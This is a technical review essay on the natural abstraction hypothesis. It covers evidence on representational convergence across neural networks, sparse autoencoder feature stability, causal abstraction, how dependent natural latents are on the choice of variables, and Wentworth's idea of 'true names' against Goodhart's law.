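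The spanning tree may be less global than it seems, because it always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *From Plato to Aristotle* that about 88% of the links shared by the vision and language models' trees were of this kind, so the measure mostly repeats the neighbour test with k = 1.

Koepke and colleagues questioned the neighbour test. Among 1,024 pictures, two models may share a nearest neighbour because there is nothing closer. With millions of pictures, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When the researchers increased the collection to 15 million items, the ten-neighbour score between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept much more of their agreement.

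But when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, so that it was always the nearest 1%, the agreement between vision and language stayed about the same. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are roughly the nearest 1%, while ten out of 15 million are the nearest one in 1.5 million. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall in agreement to this change of scale. Their explanation is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' main conclusion that vision and language models agree on broad categories and arrange the details within them differently.

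Missing information in the captions explains only part of the difference. On photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into classes, longer captions brought vision and language models closer together. Koepke and colleagues tried captions of up to 500 words, but the improvement stopped somewhere between 100 and 250. Even then, vision and language models reached only 51–58% of the agreement between two vision models, on a measure that ranks all the distances between items.

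The trend with capability is also weaker than it first appeared. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and checked whether newer ones continued the line that fits the original set. The newer models didn't follow the line when capability was measured by tests of reasoning and general knowledge, and it predicted their agreement with DINOv2 worse than guessing the average would have. The trend partly continued on the benchmarks Huh and colleagues used, which are closer to predicting text.

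Shi and colleagues argue that these studies reach different conclusions partly because their criteria differ in strength. Two models that agree on distances must also agree on neighbours, but squaring every distance in one model would change its distances and leave its neighbours the same. Shi and colleagues also think Gröger and colleagues' correction may have removed a real global trend. In one family of language models, CKA had a correlation of 0.68 with size, which the correction turned into −0.85. The trend kept its sign when Shi and colleagues compared one fixed layer instead of the best pair. It is therefore still unclear whether representations converge globally, but the evidence for coarse agreement about neighbours has held up well.

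The translation theorem guarantees only that one observer's latent is a function of the other's, and none of these measures tests that. Alice and Bob could each work out the other's latent exactly and still disagree about which of its values are close together, so a low neighbour score doesn't refute the theorem's prediction. A high score doesn't confirm it either, because two models can agree about most neighbours without either containing enough information to recover any particular concept of the other's.

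### Translation without a dictionary

A more direct test is to translate one model's representations into another's. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this for text embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing the meaning of a whole passage. Two embedding models usually give completely different numbers for the same text. The translator, vec2vec, received a million embeddings from each of two models, with no text embedded by both.

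The method maps both sets of embeddings into a common space and trains the maps to meet four conditions:

- Translated embeddings must be hard to tell apart from real ones.
- An embedding mapped into the common space and back to its own model must return to where it started.
- An embedding translated to the other model and back must do so too.
- Translation must preserve how similar the embeddings are to one another.

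In tests where Jha and colleagues removed either of the last two conditions, the translator failed completely.

To measure success, they checked how often a translated embedding was closer to the correct text's embedding than to any of the others in a batch, which had 8,192 texts in every case except the tweets, where it had 800:

| Test | Share matched correctly, from worst to best pair of models |
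|---|---|
| Questions and Wikipedia passages, as in training | 0.82–1.00 |
| Tweets | 0.53–1.00 |
| Medical records | 0.01–1.00 |
| To or from CLIP, a model also trained on images | 0.00–0.72 |

Some of the best scores come from models built on the same earlier network, whose embeddings nearly match without any translation. But vec2vec also matched over 80% of passages for every pair built on different networks, where direct comparison did no better than chance. With only 10,000 embeddings from one of the models, it matched about 1%. Its training is also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) presents a method that uses linear maps and needs less compute.

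This evidence bears on Erik and colleagues' worry that two observers might have the same information but be unable to translate it in practice. For these models, a modest network can learn the translation from unpaired examples. However, the network translates the whole representation at once, so its success doesn't show which individual concepts the models share. The poor results on medical records also suggest that some of the correspondence is specific to the kind of text used in training.

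### Shared training data

Networks may agree because they learned from the same human-made material. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) notes that the large language models it compares, including Llama, Gemma and Mistral, were trained on overlapping collections of web pages, code, books and Wikipedia articles. It adds that vision and language models at least learn from different kinds of data, but says that nobody has fully separated the effect of shared data from that of a shared world.

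Comparing vision with language doesn't remove human influence, because people decide what to photograph as well as what to write about. Someone photographing a dog usually centers it, which makes the dog easier to learn as a separate thing. Koepke and colleagues think the broad agreement on categories is to be expected from overlapping internet data.

Models of molecules and materials depend less on human descriptions. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compares 59 models whose inputs include strings of chemical symbols, the positions of atoms, and protein sequences. The models' representations were significantly aligned, and better models had more similar representations. This makes it less likely that shared captions and web pages explain all convergence. But chemists chose which molecules to include, and the result may depend on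 the measure of similarity, as it does for vision and language.

Astronomy offers a similar test. *The Platonic Universe* (2025) points out that a galaxy's shape, motion and chemical composition all result from the same stars, gas and dark matter. Researchers can therefore compare networks given data on different aspects of a galaxy with the physics that connects those aspects.

The explanation that observers share concepts because they learned from the same data is only partly a rival to Wentworth and Lorell's. Their theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions, and learning from the same data is one way that could happen. The theorem then explains why they would share some latents and not others. Shared data would be a rival explanation if networks shared concepts that appear in human labels but not in any redundant information in the things labelled. Removing the labels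 from the training data would help to distinguish these cases, but removing the overlap between two models' data would not, because there is no reason to expect observers of different worlds to agree.

### Do individual features recur?

Measures of overall similarity don't identify separate concepts inside a network. For this, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite each representation h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

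h ≈ Σ zᵢeᵢ

Each direction eᵢ is a feature, and zᵢ is how strongly it is present. On any given input, most of the zᵢ are zero. One feature might respond to percent signs and another to adverbs of frequency such as "often". If these features are the network's real concepts, retraining the SAE from a different random start should find the same ones.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that most features change from one training run to another. The study paired up the features from two runs and counted a pair as a match if their directions were within about 46° of each other. This threshold is generous, because unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles. With a dictionary of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, only 30% appeared in both runs. For the much smaller Pythia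 160M, with a dictionary of about 33,000, the figure was 42%. Even after nine runs, about 35% of the features in one run appeared in none of the others, and some of these had clear meanings.

Smaller dictionaries are more stable. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of features recurred with a dictionary of 512, 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, an early language model. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many features were stable, appearing in nearly every run, while a smaller number were unstable and appeared in almost none. Descriptions mentioned fragments of words for 39% of the unstable features and 11% of the stable ones, which more often corresponded to phrases and broader meanings.

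Taken together, the unstable features covered nearly the same region of the space in every run, but the SAEs divided that region along different directions, just as two maps of a town can have grid lines at different angles. This is compatible with the translation theorem, which doesn't guarantee that any single latent of Bob's matches one of Alice's.

SAEs aren't designed to find natural latents, so their failures don't count strongly against the theory. They are trained to reconstruct one network's representation from few features, and the training objective doesn't measure whether a feature is redundant across separate parts of the world. These experiments also train SAEs repeatedly on a single network, so they test whether SAEs give reliable results, not whether two networks learn the same concepts.

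### Different solutions to one task

Networks can also learn the same task in different ways. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda trained small networks to combine the elements of a mathematical group. An example of a group is the set of rotations and reflections that leave a square looking the same, where combining two moves means doing one after the other. Mathematicians can represent such moves by matrices in several ways. Erik and colleagues report that the networks learned different representations in different orders, even when they had the same architecture and saw the data in the same order.

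This is good evidence against a strong universality hypothesis, but it hardly tests the redundancy hypothesis. If the two moves are chosen independently, knowing one doesn't help predict the other, so the only natural latent between them is a constant. The theory gives no reason to expect the networks to share anything more.

Earlier results on larger networks were mixed too. According to Erik and colleagues, different image networks often develop similar circuits and learn to classify examples in a similar order. But the original study of convergent learning found several features that appeared in only one network, and separately trained copies of the language model BERT generalised differently to new tasks.

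More recently, *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) examined 20 pairs of networks with different training histories. After further identical training, both groups were about 98.5% accurate, but their representations still differed measurably. The networks also gave different answers on about 3% of inputs.

*Convergence Without Understanding* found a sharper difference in language models. The similarity between models' representations, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before the models reached a decision and 0.274 afterwards. The models may therefore encode a question in similar ways but process it differently. This gives more hope of finding human concepts in what an AI system perceives than in how it reasons.

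### Which variable in a network is the concept?

This evidence doesn't settle how to tell whether part of a network represents a particular concept. Researchers usually start by looking for a correlation. For example, they may train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect "dog" from a layer's activity. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that similar internal structures aren't enough to show what a network represents, because a chance correlation may look like a representation. Gerasimov and colleagues mention a case in which automatic tools gave plausible descriptions of SAE features from a network with random weights.

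Causal abstraction is a stricter criterion. A researcher proposes a simple model of how the network solves a task, matches each variable in the model to some part of the network, and checks whether changing the variable and changing its counterpart have the same effect.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. The proposed model first computes S = a + b and then adds c. To test whether a part N of the network carries S:

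1. Run the network on 4, 5 and 6, and record the activity of N, which should stand for S = 9.
2. Run the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replace the activity of N with the recorded activity.
3. Compare the output with the model's prediction, which is 9 + 3 = 12.

If N carries S and the network uses it as proposed, the output will be 12 instead of 6. The researcher repeats this for many pairs of inputs and reports how often the network and the model agree. By contrast, a probe could read S perfectly from a part of the network that has no effect on the output. Replacing the activity there would leave the output at 6, so the network and the model would disagree.

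The method has a serious weakness if we allow any correspondence between the network and the model. For example, the input layer contains a, b and c, but we can describe it equally well by a + b, b and c. If we set a + b to 9 and keep b = 2 and c = 3, a becomes 7 and the network outputs 12, as predicted. So the variable S passes the test at the input layer, even though the network hasn't added anything yet.

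The same trick works for much more complicated variables. If a layer preserves the whole input, a flexible enough translation can decode the input, choose another input with the desired value of the variable, and write that one back into the layer. Any network that gives correct answers then seems to match any algorithm that does. Researchers must therefore limit how complicated the translation can be, for instance by allowing only linear ones, but even that limit doesn't exclude the example above.

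Replacing a network's activity can also put it into a state that no real input would produce, and its behaviour in that state may not show how it normally works. The researcher also has to propose the high-level model before testing it. Natural latents could help with this by indicating which variables in the world to look for, and causal abstraction could then check whether the network uses them, since a variable can meet either condition without meeting the other.

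In a simpler kind of intervention, Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the SAE's reconstruction, put the result back into GPT-2, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next word. Removing stable features hurt its predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The stable features therefore carry information that the network uses, but the test doesn't show that each one plays the role its description suggests.

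### The missing experiments

No published study appears to have measured both the mediation and redundancy errors of a concept inside a trained neural network. The closest is Wentworth and Lorell's test on irises, which used real measurements but a simple clustering program instead of a neural network.

In March 2023, Erik and colleagues called the lack of experiments worrying, because Wentworth regarded the natural abstraction hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim. In April, September and December of 2021, he had been optimistic about running experiments soon. In his 2022 plan update, he reported that moving from theory to practice was going somewhat more slowly than expected. Erik and colleagues were not convinced that the theory was any closer to a major test than two years earlier, and thought that ordinary interpretability research was already making progress on universality without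 the theory.

Wentworth replied that he had run some fairly simple checks in the summer of 2022 on networks that recognise handwritten digits. They tested the older idea of information at a distance, not natural latents. He ran experiments when they helped him decide what was true, and cared less about producing evidence to satisfy others. He also argued that the unsettled details of the theory made it hard to know whether an experiment was measuring the right thing.

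That was a reasonable answer in 2023, when the theory still depended on infinite limits. It is less convincing now, because the 2025 theorem specifies which quantities to measure. In a later discussion, another critic wanted to see the theory used to identify the abstractions in an actual model such as GPT-2.

Part of the test would be fairly easy. A researcher could check whether "dog" is redundant over the two halves of a photograph by training a classifier on each half. Each classifier's average surprisal at the correct label, in bits, is at least as large as the true redundancy error for that half, so if both averages are low, the error is small.

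Mediation is much harder to measure, because it requires estimating everything else that the two halves of a picture have in common. Two halves of a picture of a dog would usually also share the lighting, the colour of the fur and the background, so the label "dog" alone would leave a large mediation error. An everyday concept may therefore be only part of the natural latent between the two halves, even if every person and network recognises it.

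## Does the answer depend on how the system was divided into variables?

Suppose two particles on a line are either both near position 3 or both near position −3, with equal probability. Each particle's position varies independently around that centre, following a normal distribution with variance 1. If we plot the first particle's position, X₁, against the second's, X₂, the points form two round clusters centred on (3, 3) and (−3, −3).

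The side the pair is on, S, can nearly always be inferred from either position alone, so S is nearly a natural latent. It mediates exactly between the two positions, and its redundancy errors are about 0.005 bits each. The positions have 0.989 bits of mutual information.

A physicist might instead describe the same particles by the sum and difference of their positions:

U = X₁ + X₂, V = X₁ − X₂

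This description is just as complete, because we can calculate either pair of numbers from the other. We can tell the side from the sum, which is near 6 or −6, but not from the difference, which is near 0 in both cases. U and V are independent, so they share no information, and the only natural latent between them is a constant.

Erik and colleagues use an example of this kind to argue that every definition in the programme depends on the choice of variables. Physicists often use both descriptions, and it isn't clear which is right. The translation theorem avoids the problem by assuming that Alice and Bob divide the system in the same way.

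We can also change the answer more crudely, without changing the system itself. If we list one molecule's position in the descriptions of two separate regions of a gas, that position becomes redundant. If we merge the chip's two wires into a single variable, our description no longer has two parts that share the logical value.

### Dividing by place or by time

Wentworth replied that physics supplies a strongly preferred division, because influences travel through space and time locally. It would make no sense to choose variables that mix the states of five distant patches, and an agent's senses don't mix them that way either. Within each patch the choice of coordinates doesn't matter, because for any reversible functions f and g,

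I(f(X₁);g(X₂)) = I(X₁;X₂)

To apply this to the particles, we must divide the line into places, since "particle 1" is not a place. We cut the line at 0 and use one variable to list the particles on the left with their positions, and another to do the same for the right. If the left half is empty, both particles must be on the right, so we can learn the side from either half. The halves share about 1.03 bits. The extra 0.04 bits come mostly from the rare cases in which one particle has strayed across the cut. Dividing by place recovers the same abstraction as the original description, but only if the cut is sensibly placed. If we cut the line at 10, the right half is almost always empty and the halves share almost no information.

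Erik and colleagues remained sceptical because describing a large number of particles by their centre of mass and each particle's displacement from it seems reasonable to them, even though it combines variables from distant places. Many small, local changes of variables can also add up to one that mixes the whole system. In the centre-of-mass description, the abstraction is no longer redundant because it already has its own variable. The method therefore works best on a description that does not already contain summary variables.

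Dividing the system by time works better for the particles. Suppose they stay on the same side, but their small displacements are drawn again independently at a later moment. Let one part be the whole system now and the other be the whole system later. The two parts share 0.9999 bits whether we use positions or sums and differences, because we can convert either description of a part into the other without losing information. For the same reason, the energy of an isolated gas is a natural latent between two distant times in any coordinates. But this division finds only what the system preserves, and we still have to decide what belongs to the system and how long to wait.

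Neither division helps with data that have no natural layout in space or time, such as the answers to a survey.

### Mixtures and scrambled messages

Even when people agree on how to divide a system, they can express what its parts share in more than one way. Two patches of the spinning gear share its angular velocity ω and its temperature T. The natural latent is the pair (ω, T), but (ω + T, ω − T), with both quantities in suitable units, contains the same information and is equally natural. The universality hypothesis rules out such mixtures. Erik and colleagues point out that no theorem yet supports this, because the theorems describe all the shared information at once.

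Comparing more parts may help separate the temperature T from the speed ω. Suppose a stationary metal plate touches the gear and has the same temperature. A patch of the plate shares T with the gear but not ω, so T alone is the natural latent between them. A second gear that meshes with the first but is thermally insulated from it would isolate ω. Condensation sorts information by which variables share it. With the plate but not the second gear, however, condensation would isolate only T, because two observers' latents have to match only when taken together with the more general ones above them. For example, one observer could track ω beneath T, and another could track ω + T.

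The theorems also ignore limits on computation. If Alice's latent is a message X and Bob's is f(X), where f is a one-way permutation, then H(X|f(X)) = 0 and the translation theorem holds exactly, but Alice can't unscramble Bob's latent in practice. Wentworth agreed that this was a gap and said in 2023 that it had been his main work for the past month. Erik and colleagues mention an existing version of information theory that accounts for computing limits, but it isn't clear how many of the results would still hold under it.

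The example is less of a problem if Bob has to use the latent. Suppose Alice can easily calculate her latent from X₁, and Bob can easily generate a plausible X₁ from his. Alice can then translate by calculating her latent from an X₁ that Bob generates. In the exact case this always gives the right answer, because every X₁ consistent with Bob's latent gives the same value for Alice's. A Bob who stored only f(X) could not generate X₁ either, so the scrambled latent would be useless for prediction. But Bob might keep a key for unscrambling it elsewhere, and Alice would then have to understand both the latent and the machinery that uses it.

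### Too many abstractions

Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, raised the worry that there may be too many natural abstractions rather than too few. People have several ways of talking about one another, and they use "human values" for more than one concept. Steiner thinks that if one of these concepts is natural, it is just as plausible that nearly all of them are. Two observers could then each use a natural abstraction and still mean different things by "human values".

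*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that naturalness comes in degrees. A concept is more natural if efficient learning algorithms favour it more strongly and if it is easier to point to in an efficient description of the world. AI systems should therefore tend to use the most natural concept in each cluster. For values, this might be a minimal model of what those concepts have in common. A commenter objected that this model may not be what anyone wanted. *Contra Steiner* also gives no way to calculate degrees of naturalness, so it can't show that one concept in a cluster is clearly more natural than the others.

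### Observers with other senses and goals

Alfred Harwood argued in *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) that systems share abstractions almost entirely because the systems themselves are similar. A machine with a black-and-white camera won't learn the concept of blue, and someone who has never come across a laptop won't have the concept of one. A machine with unlimited memory can list what to do in every situation, so it doesn't need general categories.

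Harwood illustrates the effect of goals with a board of 36 black and white pixels that starts in a random pattern. Two programs can flip any pixel, but both must be too short to store a separate instruction for each pixel. One program scores points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half, and Harwood expects it to learn the categories "top" and "bottom". The other scores points for white pixels on the outer rim and black pixels in the inner four-by-four square, so it should learn "rim" and "middle". Both programs receive the same input from the board, but their goals lead them to divide it differently.

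Harwood concludes that if the hypothesis requires systems to have similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems share abstractions.

The pixel game is a better test of universality than of redundancy. In a random pattern, no pixel gives any information about another, so the only natural latent is a constant, and the programs' categories come entirely from their scores. A commenter suggested putting both programs on one board, where each would need the other's categories to predict the other's moves. Even a spectator who sees only a finished board can tell which program played, because the two programs' finished boards differ at 18 of the 36 pixels, and any one of these is enough to identify the player. The player's identity is therefore an exact natural latent over those 18 pixels.

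Wentworth agreed that the systems must interact with mostly the same environment, but not that they need similar senses or goals. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, yet both became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. Another commenter made a similar point about deafblind people, who can learn to follow speech by touching a speaker's face. Wentworth said one of the clearest ways to refute the hypothesis would be to show that systems with different goals don't converge on the same concepts, as long as those goals reward general-purpose capabilities and the systems achieve them.

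Wentworth claims that reasoning has to use natural abstractions to be both correct and computationally efficient. A system could reason without them, but simulating the world particle by particle would take an enormous amount of computation, and using a bad summary would make its predictions worse.

In another exchange, a researcher asked Wentworth whether pressure is natural only because people care about large-scale patterns. An observer who cared about one molecule's exact position would gain nothing from knowing the pressure. Wentworth replied that, because of chaos, this observer can't predict where the molecule will be much later any better than the pressure, temperature and volume allow. So these quantities still summarise everything useful in the earlier measurements, even if they help little with this prediction.

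The researcher answered that this depends on which measurements the observer can make, and Wentworth agreed. An observer with other instruments starts from different information and may need a different summary. Wentworth argued that observers converge because general intelligence gradually overcomes such differences. For example, in a game whose winning conditions become clear only near the end, a good player gathers information and resources that would help with many possible goals. An agent in a similar position benefits from learning many abstractions and being able to learn more when needed.

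This answer preserves the hypothesis but limits it to generally capable agents in a shared environment. To test it fairly, researchers would have to specify in advance how capable the systems must be, then give them different senses and goals. Comparing today's AI models is a poor substitute because they learn from overlapping human data.

### Choices in physics and statistics

A later critic argued that even the gas, Wentworth's favourite example, involves choices by the observer. Boltzmann's formula for the entropy of a gas is

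S = k ln W

where W is the number of microscopic arrangements consistent with its large-scale properties. Positions and velocities vary continuously, so physicists have to divide their ranges into small cells before they can count arrangements, and classical mechanics doesn't dictate the size of the cells.

The particular choice of cell width has little effect. Each molecule has three position coordinates and three velocity coordinates, so N molecules have 6N. Halving the width of every cell adds 6N bits to the entropy at every temperature, so differences in entropy stay the same. Mutual information hardly changes either, provided the cells are already small. For the two particles on the line, halving the cells adds 2 bits to both H(X₁) + H(X₂) and H(X₁,X₂), so the difference between them, which is the mutual information, stays almost the same.

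Which arrangements an observer treats as the same matters more. Someone who can distinguish two isotopes of a gas may need to track the proportion of each, while someone who can't will use a shorter summary. The critic also notes that temperature has no single microscopic counterpart. In an ideal gas it corresponds to the molecules' average kinetic energy, but light can have a temperature too. This is a problem for defining temperature by one microscopic property, but less of a problem for natural latents, because the same oven temperature can be estimated from either the air inside or the glow from the walls, even though one consists of molecules and the other of light.

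The critic accepts the mathematics of natural latents but doubts that the important variables of the world generally satisfy its conditions. Physics uses different theories at different scales, and the transitions between them are often abrupt, so observers at very different scales might never arrive at the same concepts. The theorems can't settle this, because they only describe what follows when a natural latent exists.

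In *Reify This*, Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026) make a related criticism of interpretability research, accusing it of reification, which means treating an abstraction as if it were a tangible thing. They cite as a precedent the early study of intelligence, in which Charles Spearman and Cyril Burt used factor analysis to look for a single intelligence behind people's performance on different tasks. Factor analysis condenses the correlations among many variables into a few components. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould objected that any set of variables has such components. Weatherby and colleagues add that one could extract a component from data on oak trees, boat speeds, cat whiskers and film reviews. The psychologist Paul Meehl had likewise warned that in human affairs everything is correlated with everything.

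Natural latents have to meet a stricter standard. Suppose four normally distributed variables have pairwise correlations of 0.1. Factor analysis will find a main component, but any one variable accounts for only about a third of the component's variation, so the component is far from redundant. Any two of the variables share only 0.007 bits of information, and a constant is a nearly perfect natural latent between them, so there is no reason to infer a hidden variable.

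Badly chosen variables make the objection stronger. A survey with ten rewordings of one question will contain a latent that meets both conditions very well, but this latent may reflect only the survey's design. Low errors show that the chosen variables share something, but not that what they share matters outside the survey.

### Starting from questions

Condensation makes the choice of variables explicit by treating them as questions someone wants to answer. In *Condensation and relevance*, Demski describes the goal as "local relevance", meaning that typical questions require only small parts of the stored information. It therefore doesn't matter whether the particles' positions or their sum and difference are the system's true variables. Someone who wants to know the positions should keep the side in a shared notebook, but two separate notebooks are enough for the sum and difference.

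If the list includes all four questions, three of the answers reveal the side, so the side becomes shared information again. A wider list of questions can therefore restore an abstraction that a narrow list hides, much as Wentworth hoped when he first defined abstraction by large sets of queries. But no perfect condensation exists for the four questions, because any two answers determine the other two, as with two coin tosses and a record of whether they match.

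This approach makes the dependence explicit but doesn't remove it. Merging two questions can change the latents, just as merging two variables can, and no theorem guarantees that different observers will ask similar questions.

### Deriving the variables

A more ambitious approach is to infer the underlying variables instead of taking them as given. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) provides a language for this. It represents each possible state of a system as a combination of independent factors, like the coordinates of a point in a box. Every other variable, such as a single pixel or the temperature of a gas, is a function of these factors.

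A factored space model can include detailed variables and their summary together, which solves a problem with Bayes nets. Let X be the energies of many molecules, Y their average, and Z the average plus some measurement noise. If we know Y, learning X gives us no more information about Z. Learning Y also gives us no more information about Z if we already know X, because X determines Y. Garrabrant and colleagues show that no Bayes net with these variables can represent exactly this pattern of independence.

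The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories have no factor in common. The main theorem states that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent under every probability distribution that keeps the factors independent. The theorem also covers independence given a third variable.

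The theorem applies to finite sets of outcomes, but the same idea is useful for the two particles. Let the factors be the side S and the two particles' displacements from their centre, N₁ and N₂. Then

| Variable | Formula | History |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 3S + N₁ | S, N₁ |
| X₂ | 3S + N₂ | S, N₂ |
| U | 6S + N₁ + N₂ | S, N₁, N₂ |
| V | N₁ − N₂ | N₁, N₂ |

where S is 1 or −1. The positions have only the side in common, which is the natural latent we started with. The sum and difference have both displacements in common, so they are structurally dependent even though they are statistically independent. Their independence relies on the two displacements having equal variances, and would fail if one particle moved around more than the other.

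This seems to favour the positions only because we chose these factors. U and V are independent, so we could make them the factors instead. They would then be structurally independent, and each position would depend on both. The two models imply the same probabilities for the particles' positions. Garrabrant and colleagues note that every distribution has a trivial model with a single factor and may have many other models.

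We therefore can't tell which factors are right from observations under one set of conditions, but we might be able to with an experiment. If we shake one particle harder and the sum and difference become correlated, they can't be the independent factors under both conditions.

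## Would these variables serve as definitions that hold up under optimisation?

Suppose researchers agree on how to divide the world into variables, and find a natural latent that matches the word "honest" in nearly every recorded conversation. They then build a machine that searches for the answers that score highest on this latent. This search favours extreme cases, where the latent may no longer match the word. Wentworth wants mathematical definitions that still capture a concept under this kind of optimisation, and calls them "true names".

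### Goodhart's law

True names are meant to solve a problem known as Goodhart's law. A measure that tracks a goal in ordinary cases often stops tracking it once people make the measure a target. Wentworth tells a story about a Soviet factory that made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded the number of nails, and heavy lumps of steel when they rewarded total weight.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophy paper, examines when this happens. Suppose the value of a world is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty. Neither can fall below 0, and limited resources require that

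2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The best possible world has x = y = 3.32 and a value of 6.64. Suppose we can measure only happiness, and we maximise it starting from x = y = 3. At first, spare resources let happiness rise to 3.58 without reducing beauty, and the value goes up from 6 to 6.58. After that, each gain in happiness reduces beauty, and we end at x = 4.25 and y = 0, with a value of only 4.25.

In this model, maximising a proxy always drives everything it leaves out to the lowest possible level, but someone who starts from x = y = 2 still ends up slightly better off. Neth shows that we end up worse off than we began if, for at least one omitted feature, every possible world with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one.

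Natural latents leave out whatever appears in only one part of a system. If people value something that exists in one place, such as one person's memories, a goal defined only in terms of shared information omits it.

### A definition of "no leak"

Wentworth's main example of a true name comes from electronic security. Engineers want to stop a device from revealing its secrets through stray radio signals, so they design it so that the radio signal has zero correlation with the device's internal signals. An adversary still recovers the secrets by using more complicated statistics.

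A small case shows how. The device holds a secret bit B, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and emits a signal R:

| B | Signal | Average R | Average R² | Average R⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 or 1, equally often | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 with probability 3/4, −2 or 2 with probability 1/8 each | 0 | 1 | 4 |

B is uncorrelated with the signal, and even with its power, R². But an adversary can tell the two cases apart by averaging R⁴. With a good enough receiver, they need only a single reading, because no value of R occurs in both rows. The mutual information between B and R is therefore 1 bit, the full size of the secret.

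If the engineers instead achieve I(B;R) = 0, then for any calculation g that the adversary might carry out,

I(B;g(R)) ≤ I(B;R) = 0

This is the data processing inequality again. It covers every method of analysing the signal, including those nobody has invented yet, so more effort doesn't help the adversary. Wentworth concludes that not every definition is an imperfect proxy that will eventually fail.

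To explain how we might recognise a true name, Wentworth compares the search to physics in 1665. We could have measured force by how far it stretches a spring, but we trust the modern concept because force reliably equals mass times acceleration. For mathematical concepts, the corresponding evidence is a proof that connects one concept to another.

### Objections to the example

A commenter pointed out that a secret key can leak even if it has zero mutual information with the radio signal. Let K be one bit of the key, let E be a bit that anyone can read from the device's electricity use, and let the radio signal R be 1 when K and E differ and 0 otherwise. If K and E are independent fair coin tosses, any two of the three variables have zero mutual information, but an adversary who sees both E and R can work out K. The engineers need I(K;E,R) = 0, so a true name such as mutual information protects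 the key only when it is applied to the right variables, in this case everything the adversary can observe.

Another commenter objected that nobody can confirm zero mutual information from a finite sample. Two unrelated coins might both land heads, heads, tails, and a naive estimate of their mutual information from those three tosses would be 0.92 bits. Wentworth answered that engineers can still design systems to have almost no mutual information, just as programmers avoid infinite loops even though no general method can detect them all. The commenter replied that programmers can read their own code, but engineers have only limited observations of the physical world.

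A third participant distinguished two ways the design could fail. The engineers may overlook a channel, such as the device's vibrations, or they may know about a channel but not foresee how an adversary could exploit it. A true name prevents only the second, though it can help with the first because the engineers then know what to look for. This seems the fairest assessment of the example, and it means that a true name doesn't make a system safe against unlimited optimisation, because an adversary can always look for a channel that the engineers missed.

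"True name" also lacks an exact definition. One reader argued that a definition holds up under optimisation because it is right, and that holding up is not what makes it right. Wentworth agreed.

### Approximation or generalisation?

Wentworth's more important reply was that Goodhart's law is a problem of generalisation, not approximation. Suppose a proxy u′ is always within ε of the true value u. If x′ maximises the proxy and x* maximises the true value, then

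u(x′) ≥ u′(x′) − ε ≥ u′(x*) − ε ≥ u(x*) − 2ε

So maximising the proxy gives a result at most 2ε worse than the best achievable, however hard we search. Serious failures happen only when the proxy is badly wrong somewhere, usually far from the cases where people checked it.

The argument is correct, but the error has to be small over all uses of the system combined. Suppose each radio reading leaks 0.01 bits about a secret bit. An adversary can then guess the bit from one reading with at most about 56% accuracy. If the device keeps the same secret and each reading independently gives the right answer 56% of the time, a majority vote over a hundred readings is right about 88% of the time.

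Showing that a proxy is close everywhere is also much harder than showing that it is close on average. Suppose true honesty varies among possible answers according to a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The measured score is right for 9,999 answers in 10,000 and 20 points too high for the other one, regardless of how honest that answer is. The score's correlation with honesty is 0.98. The top 1% of answers by score have an average honesty of 2.6, so moderate selection works well. But the top 0.01% are almost all overrated answers, whose average honesty is 0.

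*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) draws on mathematical results that describe this pattern more generally. Optimising a proxy keeps helping mainly when extreme errors in the proxy are rarer than extreme values of the goal. When they are more common, further optimisation can become useless or harmful. Those results cover particular families of distributions, but Maier and colleagues think the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because a proxy for human preferences leaves so many things unconstrained. They add that nobody can predict where optimisation will stop helping without a mathematical description of the goal, which we don't have. They propose limiting optimisation, whereas Wentworth proposes finding a better definition.

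### Is "natural latent" the true name of "abstraction"?

By Wentworth's standard, the best evidence for natural latents is how tightly theorems connect them to other concepts. Few proposed definitions of a concept have both a uniqueness theorem and a necessity theorem, as natural latents do. An exact natural latent is unique apart from the labels on its values, and Wentworth and Lorell's conditions are the weakest that guarantee translation to an unrestricted observer.

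But these theorems only establish the right definition of a latent that is guaranteed to translate, and "abstraction" may mean more than that. Two networks that learn to report whether two coins match share a useful concept, although it isn't a natural latent over the coins. Condensation gives the place in the three photographs its own notebook, even though only two of them reveal it. If the place counts as an abstraction, the natural latent over all three photographs is too narrow a definition.

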